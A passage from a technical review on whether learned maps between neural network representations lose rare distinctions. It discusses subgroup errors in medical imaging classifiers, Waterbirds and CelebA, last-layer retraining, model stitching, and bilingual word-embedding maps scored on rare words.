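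The third method, *algorithmic measurement*, searches for subgroups automatically. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the network's internal vectors for all test images of one class and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres. They did this for each k from two to five, each time picking the two clusters with the largest difference in error rate and ignoring any with 100 images or fewer. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

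This worked for chest drains, which appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster, so a doctor comparing the two would probably notice the difference. It failed on the limb X-rays, where hardware appeared in 26% of one cluster and 29% of the other, and degenerative disease in 8% and 12%. The network's vectors may still have contained these distinctions, because k-means separates vectors by their largest differences, and a linear probe trained on labelled examples might have found a smaller one. Later methods, such as the one in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), look for subgroups that are coherent and on which the classifier performs poorly.

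### Rarity is one cause among several

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose four reasons why a network may do badly on a subgroup: few examples, inaccurate labels, subtle visual signs, and a spurious feature that the subgroup lacks. In the limb X-rays, frequency alone was a poor guide to how well the network detected a subgroup. Metal hardware was the rarest labelled subgroup but the easiest to detect, because it stands out on an X-ray. Degenerative disease, the most common, was the hardest to detect. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of the cases a radiologist identified were labelled "abnormal". If the test labels have the same fault, some of the network's apparent errors may be correct.

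In the hip fracture data, sensitivity is only loosely related to how common each fracture type is. Subtrochanteric fractures were less than half as common as cervical ones, yet the network detected a larger share of them. With 29 cases, though, a single miss changes the sensitivity by more than three percentage points. The suspected causes also occur together in all three datasets, so the results cannot show how much each contributes.

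In *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained networks on image and text datasets, raising one subgroup's share of the examples from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps while keeping the total number fixed. On chest X-rays, the network was equally accurate on old patients whether the fine-tuning data contained no old patients or only old patients. On skin-lesion photographs, it was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data contained none from that source. Neither a subgroup's share of the pretraining data nor the network's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted whether more examples from that subgroup would help.

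The distance between the subgroups in the pretrained network's representation was a better predictor. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for networks in which only the last layer is fine-tuned. Suppose that, among inputs with the same label, the distributions of two subgroups' vectors differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event). If the label frequencies stay the same, changing the mix of subgroups changes the accuracy on either one by at most $4\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy. A rare subgroup whose vectors resemble those of a common one can benefit from the common one's examples. Rarity is more likely to hurt accuracy on a subgroup whose vectors are distinct, and only such a subgroup has a distinction that a later map could lose.

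Label errors can lower accuracy on a subgroup even when the subgroup's size stays the same. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped labels only within the two smallest groups of a dataset of bird photographs. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, a training method that other researchers had designed to cope with wrong labels fell from 88.1% to 7.5% accuracy on the worst group. Even at 60%, the flipped labels made up only about 3% of all training labels. Jo and colleagues' own method still reached 78.3% on the worst group at that level.

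Subgroups also overlap, so it is easy to attribute errors to the wrong property. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that a network reading mammograms was more likely to miss abnormalities that involved architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with missed findings, although density did affect false alarms. Breaking results down by the patient data a hospital records may therefore miss the main problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) raises this concern about medical imaging in general.

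### Waterbirds and CelebA

The chest drain is a spurious feature because it goes with the label "collapsed lung" without being part of the condition. Researchers study such features with benchmarks in which they know every group in advance. Sagawa and colleagues made the *Waterbirds* dataset by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training data appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label. Of the 4,795 training images, only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. In *CelebA*, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

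Sagawa and colleagues trained the bird classifier mentioned earlier on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, the same kind of network reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. If the worst group is also the smallest, its errors add only about half a percentage point to the average error on either dataset.

Both networks had correctly classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's *training* images, so the failure appeared only on new images. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in a simulation with a linear classifier. The classifier used the spurious feature for most examples and fitted the exceptions using random noise in their other features. Fitting the noise gave the right answers in training but doesn't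 help with new examples, because their noise is different.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights much more strongly and stopping training early. Either change prevented the networks from fitting every training image and lowered accuracy on the rare groups. With the strong penalty, the Waterbirds network classified 97.6% of all training images correctly but only 35.7% of those in the worst group. On new images, its accuracy was 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group. With early stopping, accuracy on new images was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. These are real examples of the weight-penalty and slow-learning effects from the previous section.

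Ordinary training on these benchmarks still gives much the same result. Jo and colleagues report 97.3% average and 62.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.9% and 47.7% on CelebA. Their method, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the rare groups, raises worst-group accuracy to 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, but lowers average accuracy to 92.7% and 91.2%. Choosing by average accuracy would therefore favor the ordinarily trained network, which does poorly on blond men in CelebA.

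Better pretrained features have narrowed the gap on Waterbirds. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) trained a linear classifier on the vectors of DINOv2, a family of image models pretrained without labels. With the largest model, the classifier reached 97.8% accuracy on the test set and 92.8% on the worst group, without group information. With the smallest, worst-group accuracy was 72.7%. But on a harder version of Spawrious, another benchmark with misleading backgrounds, the largest model's classifier reached 79.7% overall and only 52.4% on the worst group. A high score on Waterbirds is thus no longer strong evidence that a classifier can cope with spurious features elsewhere. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticizes such benchmarks more broadly because they cover few tasks and researchers know the groups and spurious features beforehand.

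Averages can hide the same failure in a classifier's estimates of its own uncertainty. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. They chose the score threshold for including a label so that the set would contain the right label 90% of the time. In one experiment on Waterbirds, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap without retraining the network. However, the new thresholds do not help the network recognise the birds, since a set with both "waterbird" and "landbird" always contains the right label.

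### Refitting the last layer

A network that labels a waterbird on land as a landbird might have failed to record the bird's features, or it might have recorded them and relied on the background anyway. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities with a simple procedure:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
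2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last one.
3. Take a small set of other images and keep equal numbers from each group.
4. Train a new last layer on the frozen network's vectors for these images.

The new layer is a linear classifier, so the procedure trains a linear probe for the label on a balanced sample. If the probe succeeds, the frozen vectors must have held the distinction. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the procedure on the two image datasets and on two text datasets, MultiNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and CivilComments (recognising toxic comments).

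| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ordinary training | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, refitting a single layer removed most of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which suggests that the networks had already learned the features needed to classify the worst group. Another experiment supports this interpretation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but rose to 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of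 a network trained only on birds against grey.

They had started from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, which may already have contained good features for birds, so they also trained smaller networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise: one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the easy half. On test images where the halves disagreed, the networks got every answer wrong in the worst group. Yet a new linear classifier trained on the same networks' vectors could accurately identify the bottom half when it showed digits or clothes. For cars and trucks, it could do so only if the halves had disagreed in some of the training images, though 1% of them was enough.

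The exception resembles gradient starvation, in which learning an easy feature leaves too little training signal for a hard one. It also limits what the successes prove, because a network can fail to learn a feature well if fitting the training data never requires it. Because the test used a linear classifier, the vectors may still have encoded the difference between cars and trucks in a form that only a nonlinear classifier could detect.

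### Why a new last layer helps

The benefit of refitting the last layer comes mainly from the balanced data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of rare to common examples separately in the original training data and the refitting data. Refitting tended to help only when the refitting data were better balanced than the original training data. Networks trained from the start on equally balanced data reached similar worst-group accuracy.

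Hill and colleagues had first suspected a different explanation, *neural collapse*, in which long training can move all the vectors of a class towards a single point. Common examples would dominate that point, and refitting on images new to the network might undo the damage. They measured how far the vectors in a class had contracted. They found no complete collapse on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, so the subgroups within a class had not merged into one point.

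As in the earlier ridge-penalty example, a penalty on large weights bears hardest on directions in which the data vary little, and this explains part of the last layer's preference for the background. Holstege and colleagues rewrite the loss of a linear classifier in coordinates that give every direction of the data the same variance. If $v_j$ is the classifier's weight along direction $j$ in these coordinates, $\lambda_j$ is the original variance of that direction and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, the penalty becomes

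$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

If the background varies more than the features that identify the bird, the classifier relies more on the background. Rescaling the frozen vectors so that all directions have equal variance removes this bias. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points without group labels. On MultiNLI, it made no significant difference, perhaps because the spurious feature there, words such as "never", does not lie along the directions with the largest variance.

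How much a new last layer can recover depends on the vectors it receives. Octadion and colleagues refitted the last layer on features from a deliberately simple training run. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.0% to 81.2% on Waterbirds and from 41.6% to 85.1% on CelebA. On the harder version of Spawrious, Rammohan and colleagues reached 73.9% with balanced refitting on the largest DINOv2 model but only 49.9% on the smallest.

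### From last layers to maps between representations

The last layer of a classifier is a small learned map. In the networks that Octadion and colleagues used for Waterbirds, it turns as many as 2,048 numbers into a score for each of two classes. Refitting this layer shows that it can discard much of the information in its input about a rare group while its average accuracy stays above 97%. A stitching layer or a sparse autoencoder that takes the same vectors as input could do the same, and a good probe result on those vectors would not reveal the loss.

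A classifier's last layer is an imperfect comparison for a map between representations. The last layer is trained only to produce the label, so it can drop all other information without raising its loss. A map trained to reproduce whole vectors has a higher loss for every difference it drops, though only slightly higher if the difference is rare. The benchmarks also concern distinctions that help predict the labels. Recording the shape of a bill helps a network learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds, even if it later relies on the background. Separating a dangerous subtype from other abnormal scans helps less when the labels are only "benign" and "abnormal", so the success of refitting on Waterbirds is weak evidence about whether the subtype would be in the network's vectors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not refit the last layer of their chest X-ray network, so their study doesn't show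 whether its vectors held better evidence of a collapsed lung without a drain than its output did.

None of these experiments fits a map from one network's vectors to another's and then probes for the rare group on both sides. Finding out how often such a map loses a rare distinction requires measurements on the maps themselves.

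## Does a successful stitch show that two networks hold the same distinctions?

Model stitching tests a map between two networks directly. A researcher fits the stitching layer, runs the joined network on new inputs and compares its accuracy with that of the intact receiver. Many researchers have taken a small difference as evidence that the two networks represent their inputs in similar ways. If that inference is sound, a good stitch would be an easy way to check that a map has kept a rare subtype, but whether it is sound depends on what the stitching layer has to reproduce during training.

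### Three training objectives

In the notation introduced earlier, the joined network is $h = g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$, and training changes only the stitching layer $T$. Athanasiadis and colleagues list the objectives in use:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{label matching:} \quad & \min_T \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x),\, y)\big] \\
\text{output matching:} \quad & \min_T \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x),\, g(x))\big] \\
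\text{direct matching:} \quad & \min_T \; \mathbb{E}\big[\|T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\|\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $g(x)$ is the intact receiver's list of class probabilities for the input $x$, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training inputs.

Under label matching, $T$ has to pass on only the information that the late layers use to pick the right class. Under output matching, it also has to pass on what affects the receiver's confidence. If the receiver gives "abnormal" a probability of 99% for mild cases and 90% for the dangerous subtype, $T$ can lower its loss by keeping the two groups distinct. Direct matching covers every entry of the receiver's vector, including entries that the late layers don't use. All three losses are averages, so merging a rare group with a common one raises each of them only slightly.

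### Why researchers read a good stitch as similarity

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to test whether two networks "capture the same visual information". Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with an error rate of 43% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced its first convolutional layer with that of another network trained on ImageNet, the error stayed at 43%. Replacing all five convolutional layers raised it to 50%. With a sender trained to recognise places instead of objects, the error was 43% after replacing the first layer and 65% after replacing all five. Without a trained stitching layer, the error was above 99%. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are interchangeable, and hence equivalent, while deeper ones are more specific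 to their task.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, contrasted a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every successful network has its own internal representation, with an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same one. They measured the *stitching penalty*, the error of the joined network minus that of the receiver. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and at most about 5 points between networks trained with labels and networks that had learned their features without labels. They took these results as support for the Anna Karenina scenario.

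They also considered whether the stitching layer itself could explain the successful stitches. When they used an untrained network as the sender, the penalty was high, especially at later layers, so in that experiment a linear layer could not make up for a poor sender.

One of their experiments tested whether a network keeps distinctions that its training does not require. They trained a network only to tell animals from objects in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and then stitched its early layers into an ordinary ten-class network. For about the first half of the layers, the sender's layers worked as well as the receiver's own, so they had kept enough detail to separate cats from dogs even though the sender's training labels did not. Stitches at later layers did progressively worse. Each class makes up a tenth of the data, so the experiment does not show what happens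 to a rare one.

More recent work often draws a narrower conclusion from a good stitch. *KLAS* (2026), which joins networks to save computation, takes a high score to mean that the sender's vectors contain enough information for the receiver's task, even if their geometry differs from the receiver's. The difference between the two readings matters more as people use stitching to build systems as well as analyze them. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026), for example, uses it to keep a self-driving policy compatible with an updated perception network.

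### What the stitching gap measures

Almudévar and Ortega express the narrower reading as an equation. Let $Z_1$ be the sender's vector, $Z_2$ the receiver's vector and $Y$ the label. The class of readers $\mathcal{V}$ contains the receiver's late layers, applied either to $Z_2$ or to $T(Z_1)$ for any stitching layer $T$ that the researcher allows. The usable information about $Y$ that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$ is then

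$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\; \min_T L(h) - L(g)\Big),$$

where $L(h)$ and $L(g)$ are the average cross-entropies of the joined network and the intact receiver. If the best stitch has an average loss of 0.25 bits and the receiver has 0.20, the sender lacks 0.05 bits of usable information about the label. A more flexible stitching layer or different late layers could give another figure for the same two networks.

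A gap of zero in the equation means that two averages are equal, and it concerns only $Y$. The sender may still lack information about any property of the input that the label does not depend on.

A small gap in one direction does not imply a small gap in the other. A sender can contain everything the receiver uses and much more, so Almudévar and Ortega require a good stitch in both directions before calling two representations functionally similar. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers and found that the scores in the two directions often differed considerably.

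They also prove that if two representations contain the same information about a label $Y$, in the strict sense that neither adds anything to the other, then they contain the same information about any coarser label $Y' = \varphi(Y)$, such as "animal" for both "cat" and "dog". This is because anything that determines the finer label also determines the coarser one. The reverse does not hold, since two networks can contain the same information about whether something is an animal or an object while only one of them distinguishes cats from dogs.

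Almudévar and Ortega tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader ones. They kept the networks fixed and changed only the task. Similarity on the 20 classes was at least as high as on the 100 classes, apart from rare exceptions among very similar pairs, which they attribute to training noise.

Equal accuracy on the fine task is a weaker condition than the strict one in the proof. Suppose a receiver mistakes some cats for dogs, and the joined network mistakes the same number of cats for trucks. Their ten-class accuracies match, but only the joined network confuses animals with objects.

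### A perfect stitch that misses the dangerous cases

Suppose a receiver sorts scans into ten equally common diagnoses. One of them, "nodule", covers both ordinary nodules and a few dangerous ones. The sender's vector has ten entries, with a 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 elsewhere. The receiver's vector has the same ten entries and an eleventh, which is 1 for dangerous nodules and 0 for every other scan. The receiver's late layers use only the first ten entries to compute the diagnosis.

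A stitching layer that copies the ten entries and sets the eleventh to zero reproduces the receiver's output exactly on every scan. The gap is zero under both label matching and output matching. It is also zero in the other direction, because a map from the receiver to the sender can drop the eleventh entry. By the two-way standard, the networks are functionally similar on the ten-class task. Yet the sender gives all nodules the same vector, so no reader can recover the dangerous ones from it. The stitch would still be perfect if half of all nodules were dangerous, so this result does not depend on rarity.

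A task that required telling dangerous nodules from ordinary ones would reveal the difference. If the late layers used the eleventh entry for this, the sender would lack 1 bit per scan on a balanced sample of nodules.

The missing entry increases the error in direct matching, but only slightly when one group is rare, as with any merger. The best possible stitch still explains 99.89% of the variance if 1% of nodules are dangerous, compared with 97.4% if half are.

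A perfect score does not show that the map between two networks keeps the subtype, even when both networks record it. Suppose the sender is an exact copy of the receiver, with all eleven entries. Under label matching, the late layers still ignore the eleventh entry of $T$'s output, so that entry does not affect the joined network's diagnoses, and the row of $T$ that produces it gets no gradient during training. The row keeps its initial values unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it to zero. If a detector for dangerous nodules had been built on the receiver's eleventh entry and was then applied to the stitched vectors, its readings would be arbitrary if the row kept its initial values, and the same for every scan if the row shrank to zero.

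### Stitching colours into digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that trained networks behave in much the same way. They used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained networks to rely on different properties. One network learned to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to use shape. Another learned to name the colour of plain patches without digits.

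In the stitching test, each digit had its own background colour. The shape network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly, and 99.9% when the colour network's early layers replaced its own. Every sender that Smith and colleagues tried in this setting beat the intact receiver, at every layer where they joined the networks.

Almudévar and Ortega's equation predicts this result. In these images the colour determines the digit, so the colour network has all the information about the label, but this does not mean that it recognises digits. Similarly, a sender that detected the chest drains described earlier might stitch well into a receiver that detected collapsed lungs, if drains and collapsed lungs nearly always occurred together in the test data.

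A network trained on colours could still pass some information about shape to the receiver. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a receiver trained on greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitching layer on plain colour patches with no digits in them, each colour standing for one class. The joined network reached 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on digits. A simple stitching layer can therefore turn ten colours into ten patterns that the late layers classify as ten different digits. The higher accuracy does not show that colours make a better input, because the two figures come from different tests. An untrained sender also reached 100%, because plain colours remain easy to tell apart after passing through random layers.

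The sender does not need to be a network at all. Smith and colleagues drew one random vector for each class, made thousands of noisy copies of it and stitched these copies into trained receivers. With a receiver trained on ImageNet, they got these results:

| Where the noise entered the receiver | Accuracy on the noise classes |
|---|---|
| Before the first block of layers | 4.8% |
| Before the second block | 4.1% |
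| Before the third block | 96.6% |
| At later points | 100% |
| Intact receiver on ImageNet photographs | 76.1% |

Another experiment stitched a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. When stitched at later layers, the joined network matched the original's accuracy. The stitching layer kept all ten digits distinct but mapped each one to the wrong class in the receiver. A probe trained on the stitched vectors could still separate the digits, but reading them with the receiver's existing labels would give the wrong digit every time.

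Smith and colleagues also stitched a network trained on ImageNet photographs into one trained to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms, which are images of sound. The joined network classified photographs from ten classes with 88.4% accuracy when the join came just before the last layer, but only 15.4% when it came before the first block. The bird-song network's accuracy on its own task was 78.0%.

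Some stitches failed wherever the two networks were joined. A network trained on images with altered textures, which has to rely more on shape, reached at most 49.2% accuracy when stitched into an ordinary ImageNet network that reaches 76.1% on its own.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a stitch succeeds when the sender's vectors form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters represent. When they spread the noise around each class vector more widely, accuracy with a digit receiver fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. If they are right, a successful stitch depends on the separation between labelled classes and gives no information about subtypes within a cluster, because the stitching layer can move the whole cluster at once.

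Researchers usually fit the stitching layer on the receiver's own task. The experiments with noise, bird song and plain colours depart from this procedure, and they show more about how flexible the stitching layer is than about the typical comparison of two similar classifiers. The experiment with digits on matching colours follows the usual procedure, and it alone is enough to show that a good stitch does not imply shared distinctions.

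The same study also casts doubt on stitching as a way to rank representations. The colour network's early layers improved the shape network, but the shape network's early layers also improved the colour network, from 68.6% to 98.5% on the same images, so an improvement alone doesn't show which layers are better. Stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitching layer itself had learned something that improved accuracy.

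### Matching the vectors directly

A few months earlier, Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, criticised label matching on different grounds. They stitched layers of a network to other layers of the same network and checked whether each layer scored as most similar to itself. With label matching, it did in only 63.75% of cases for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and 24.17% for a small vision transformer. With direct matching, it did in every case.

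Balogh and Jelasity traced the problem to the vectors that label matching produces. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the receiver's normal vectors from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors separated the label-matched vectors from the normal ones almost completely, even when the joined network was highly accurate. The stitching layer produced vectors that the receiver never produces itself but that lead its late layers to the right answer. Direct matching fits the stitched vectors to the receiver's normal ones. When it gave a high score, the detectors generally classified the stitched vectors as normal.

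Direct matching was also better at finding corresponding layers in separately trained networks, though much less so for transformers:

| How the similarity was measured | ResNet-18 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Label matching, by accuracy | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by distance between vectors | 92.5% | 25.2% |

Direct matching has a clear advantage for studying lost distinctions because it requires the stitching layer to reproduce differences that the late layers ignore, such as the eleventh entry in the nodule example. But it weights each difference by its size and frequency, regardless of its importance. Lenc and Vedaldi saw a related problem in 2014, when they fitted maps to undo the effect of turning an image upside down. From the third convolutional layer on, maps fitted to the vectors reproduced them more closely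 than maps fitted to the labels did, but led to more classification errors. A small vector error can lie in the very directions that the late layers need.

Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failed label-matched stitch as evidence that two networks differ, because the objective is so permissive. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, since a failure may only mean that training did not find a suitable map. They trained some of their stitching layers for just 20 passes through the data, without tuning. A failed stitch is therefore convincing evidence of a difference only if longer training and other settings also fail.

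### Testing inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues respond directly to the experiments of Smith and colleagues. In their view, ordinary stitching goes wrong because it overlooks which inputs each network treats as the same. They call two inputs *identically represented* if the sender gives them nearly the same vector. Their method, invariance-aware stitching, has four steps:

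1. Take a training image and compute the sender's vector for it.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels for 200 steps, until the sender gives the synthetic image nearly the same vector.
3. Train the stitching layer on such synthetic images, using the receiver's response to them as the target.
4. Test the joined network on real images.

Suppose the original image shows a cat. The synthetic image gives the stitching layer almost the same input. If the receiver responds to the synthetic image as it does to the cat, the stitching layer learns the usual map. If the receiver responds differently, the stitching layer learns to turn the sender's cat vectors into something else, and the joined network performs poorly on real cat images. The method cannot work with label matching, because the target is the label "cat" however the receiver responds to the synthetic image.

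Athanasiadis and colleagues score a stitch by comparing the joined network's class probabilities with those of the intact receiver on each image. Two networks that make the same number of errors, but on different images, therefore do not count as a perfect match.

In one experiment, several senders were stitched into the same CIFAR-10 classifier. One sender had been trained on images with added coloured pixels that revealed the class, and it did little better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Under ordinary stitching, it still appeared highly similar to the receiver in the deep layers, even with direct matching. Under invariance-aware stitching, its agreement with the receiver quickly fell to chance as the join moved deeper. Agreement fell more gradually for senders whose training was closer to the receiver's.

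Another experiment added coloured pixels that were absent from both networks' training data. Ordinary stitching layers learned to exploit these pixels under all the objectives. Invariance-aware stitching with targets from the receiver greatly reduced this effect, often almost eliminating it. Athanasiadis and colleagues found similar patterns in other network designs and on larger images.

With output matching on one large vision transformer, the method could not recover the map from the network to itself, which only copies the vector. Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that no independent standard of functional similarity exists, so they judge their method by whether it gives sensible answers where people have strong expectations.

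Invariance-aware stitching starts with the right kind of comparison for finding a hidden subtype. In the nodule example, the sender gives an ordinary and a dangerous nodule identical vectors, while the receiver's vectors differ in the eleventh entry. If the synthetic images included both kinds, direct matching would detect the conflict. Output matching would miss it, because the receiver gives both kinds the same ten probabilities. But the method doesn't steer the synthetic images towards dangerous nodules, and its final score is again an average over test images. A more specific test would search for pairs of inputs that the sender merges and the receiver separates. Such adversarial tests provide further evidence about a map, as do causal tests that change the vectors and observe the output.

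### Rare groups in stitching scores

Theoretical guarantees about stitching also weight inputs by frequency. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) connect stitching with *kernel alignment*, which compares two networks by how similar each makes every pair of inputs. They prove that kernel alignment can bound the extra loss of a stitched network, provided that the output of the late layers changes at most in proportion to changes in the vectors. Both sides of the bound are averages, and kernel alignment is averaged over pairs of inputs. If a subtype makes up one input in a thousand, only about 0.2% of pairs contain one case of it, and only one pair in a million contains two.

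Researchers' thresholds for a good stitch are also too loose to catch failures on rare groups. In one analysis, Almudévar and Ortega count functional similarity as high when the joined network keeps more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. If the receiver is right 90% of the time, the joined network can lose almost 4.5 percentage points and still qualify, so it could get every example wrong in a group that makes up 4% of the data.

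The number of images used to fit the map also matters. Balogh and Jelasity started each stitching layer from a direct match based on 100 training images. A random sample of that size has about a 90% chance of missing a subtype that occurs once in a thousand images. A map fitted to such a sample may still preserve the subtype if the directions that separate it also vary among the common images. Otherwise, the sample contains no information about how to map those directions.

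These stitching experiments show that a stitch can succeed even when a distinction is missing, and the nodule example shows that this can happen at any frequency. But none of the experiments varies the frequency of a subgroup while keeping everything else the same, so they do not measure how much more often a stitching layer loses a distinction when it is rare, or how rare a distinction has to be before direct matching stops preserving it.

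## Do maps between the word embeddings of two languages fail on rare words?

Maps between word embeddings give more direct evidence than stitching about the effect of rarity, because researchers have scored them separately on common and rare words. Most of this work dates from 2013 to 2021. Large language models have since replaced these maps in practical translation, so the scores no longer represent current translation quality, but they still show how the accuracy of a learned map changes with word frequency.

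### Fitting and scoring a word map

As explained earlier, a word map is a matrix $W$ fitted to pairs of known translations, and a nearest-neighbour lookup then translates other words. Researchers train the word vectors separately for each language and call the known pairs the *seed dictionary*. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, put no constraint on $W$. The later, orthogonal version solves the *Procrustes problem*:

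$$\min_{W^{\top}W = I} \; \sum_i \|W x_i - y_i\|^2.$$

If all vectors have length 1, each term equals $2 - 2\cos(Wx_i, y_i)$, so the best $W$ maximises the average cosine similarity of the seed pairs. Each pair has equal weight, however often its words occur in text, so rare words have too little influence only if they are missing from the seed dictionary. They often are. Mikolov and colleagues, for example, used the 5,000 most frequent source words as seeds and tested the map on the next 1,000.

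The usual score is *precision at 1*, the share of test words for which the nearest target word is a correct translation. Precision at 5 is the share for which at least one of the five nearest target words is correct. Both are averages over whichever words the test dictionary contains.

### Test dictionaries made of frequent words

Much research on word translation relies on MUSE, according to *Comparable Corpora* (2025). MUSE is a set of dictionaries for 110 language pairs that Conneau and colleagues released with their mapping software. For the Romance languages, most of its word forms are among the 10,000 most frequent in their language. Many are also names. *Lost in Evaluation* (2019) found that removing proper nouns from the test sets changed the ranking of five leading systems.

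Frequent words can also determine which map a researcher uses. When the MUSE software fits a map without a seed dictionary, it normally keeps the version with the best score on the 10,000 most frequent words, as *A Resource-Free Evaluation Metric for Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings Based on Graph Modularity* (2019) explains. MUSE would therefore keep a version that did slightly better on those words even if it did much worse on all others.

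### Accuracy on rare words and rare forms

Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, built 40 dictionaries that include rare words. They paired words that lexical databases listed under the same meaning, then added each word's inflected forms, such as the tenses of a verb. The dictionaries translate in both directions between every pair of five Slavic languages and every pair of five Romance languages. The Romance dictionaries in MUSE list an average of 3% of the possible forms of the verbs they contain, compared with 67% in the new dictionaries.

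They also kept all forms of a word in the same part of the data. In MUSE, a fifth of the test words were forms of a word that also appeared in the training dictionary, which makes the test easier.

Czarnowska and colleagues tested three mapping methods and found the same trends in all three. With the best method, precision at 1 from Catalan to Portuguese was 83% for the 10,000 most frequent source words and 40% for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000. It was 62.8% over all test words that occurred in the text used to train the vectors, and 41.1% after the researchers added forms that never occurred there. A test limited to the 10,000 most frequent words would therefore have overstated accuracy by about 20 percentage points without the added forms and 42 with them. The 83% figure is closer to the accuracy a reader of ordinary text would see, since frequent words make up most of it. But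 ordinary dictionaries already contain those words, so Czarnowska and colleagues argue that the method is mainly useful for words that dictionaries lack.

Accuracy also varied greatly between forms of the same verbs. These are results for French to Spanish:

| French verb form | Share of forms among the 50,000 most frequent words | Precision at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive ("to lose") | 72% | 50.6% |
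| Conditional, third person singular ("she would lose") | 5% | 41.0% |
| Future, third person plural ("they will lose") | 4% | 34.7% |
| Imperative, second person plural ("lose!") | 7% | 1.5% |

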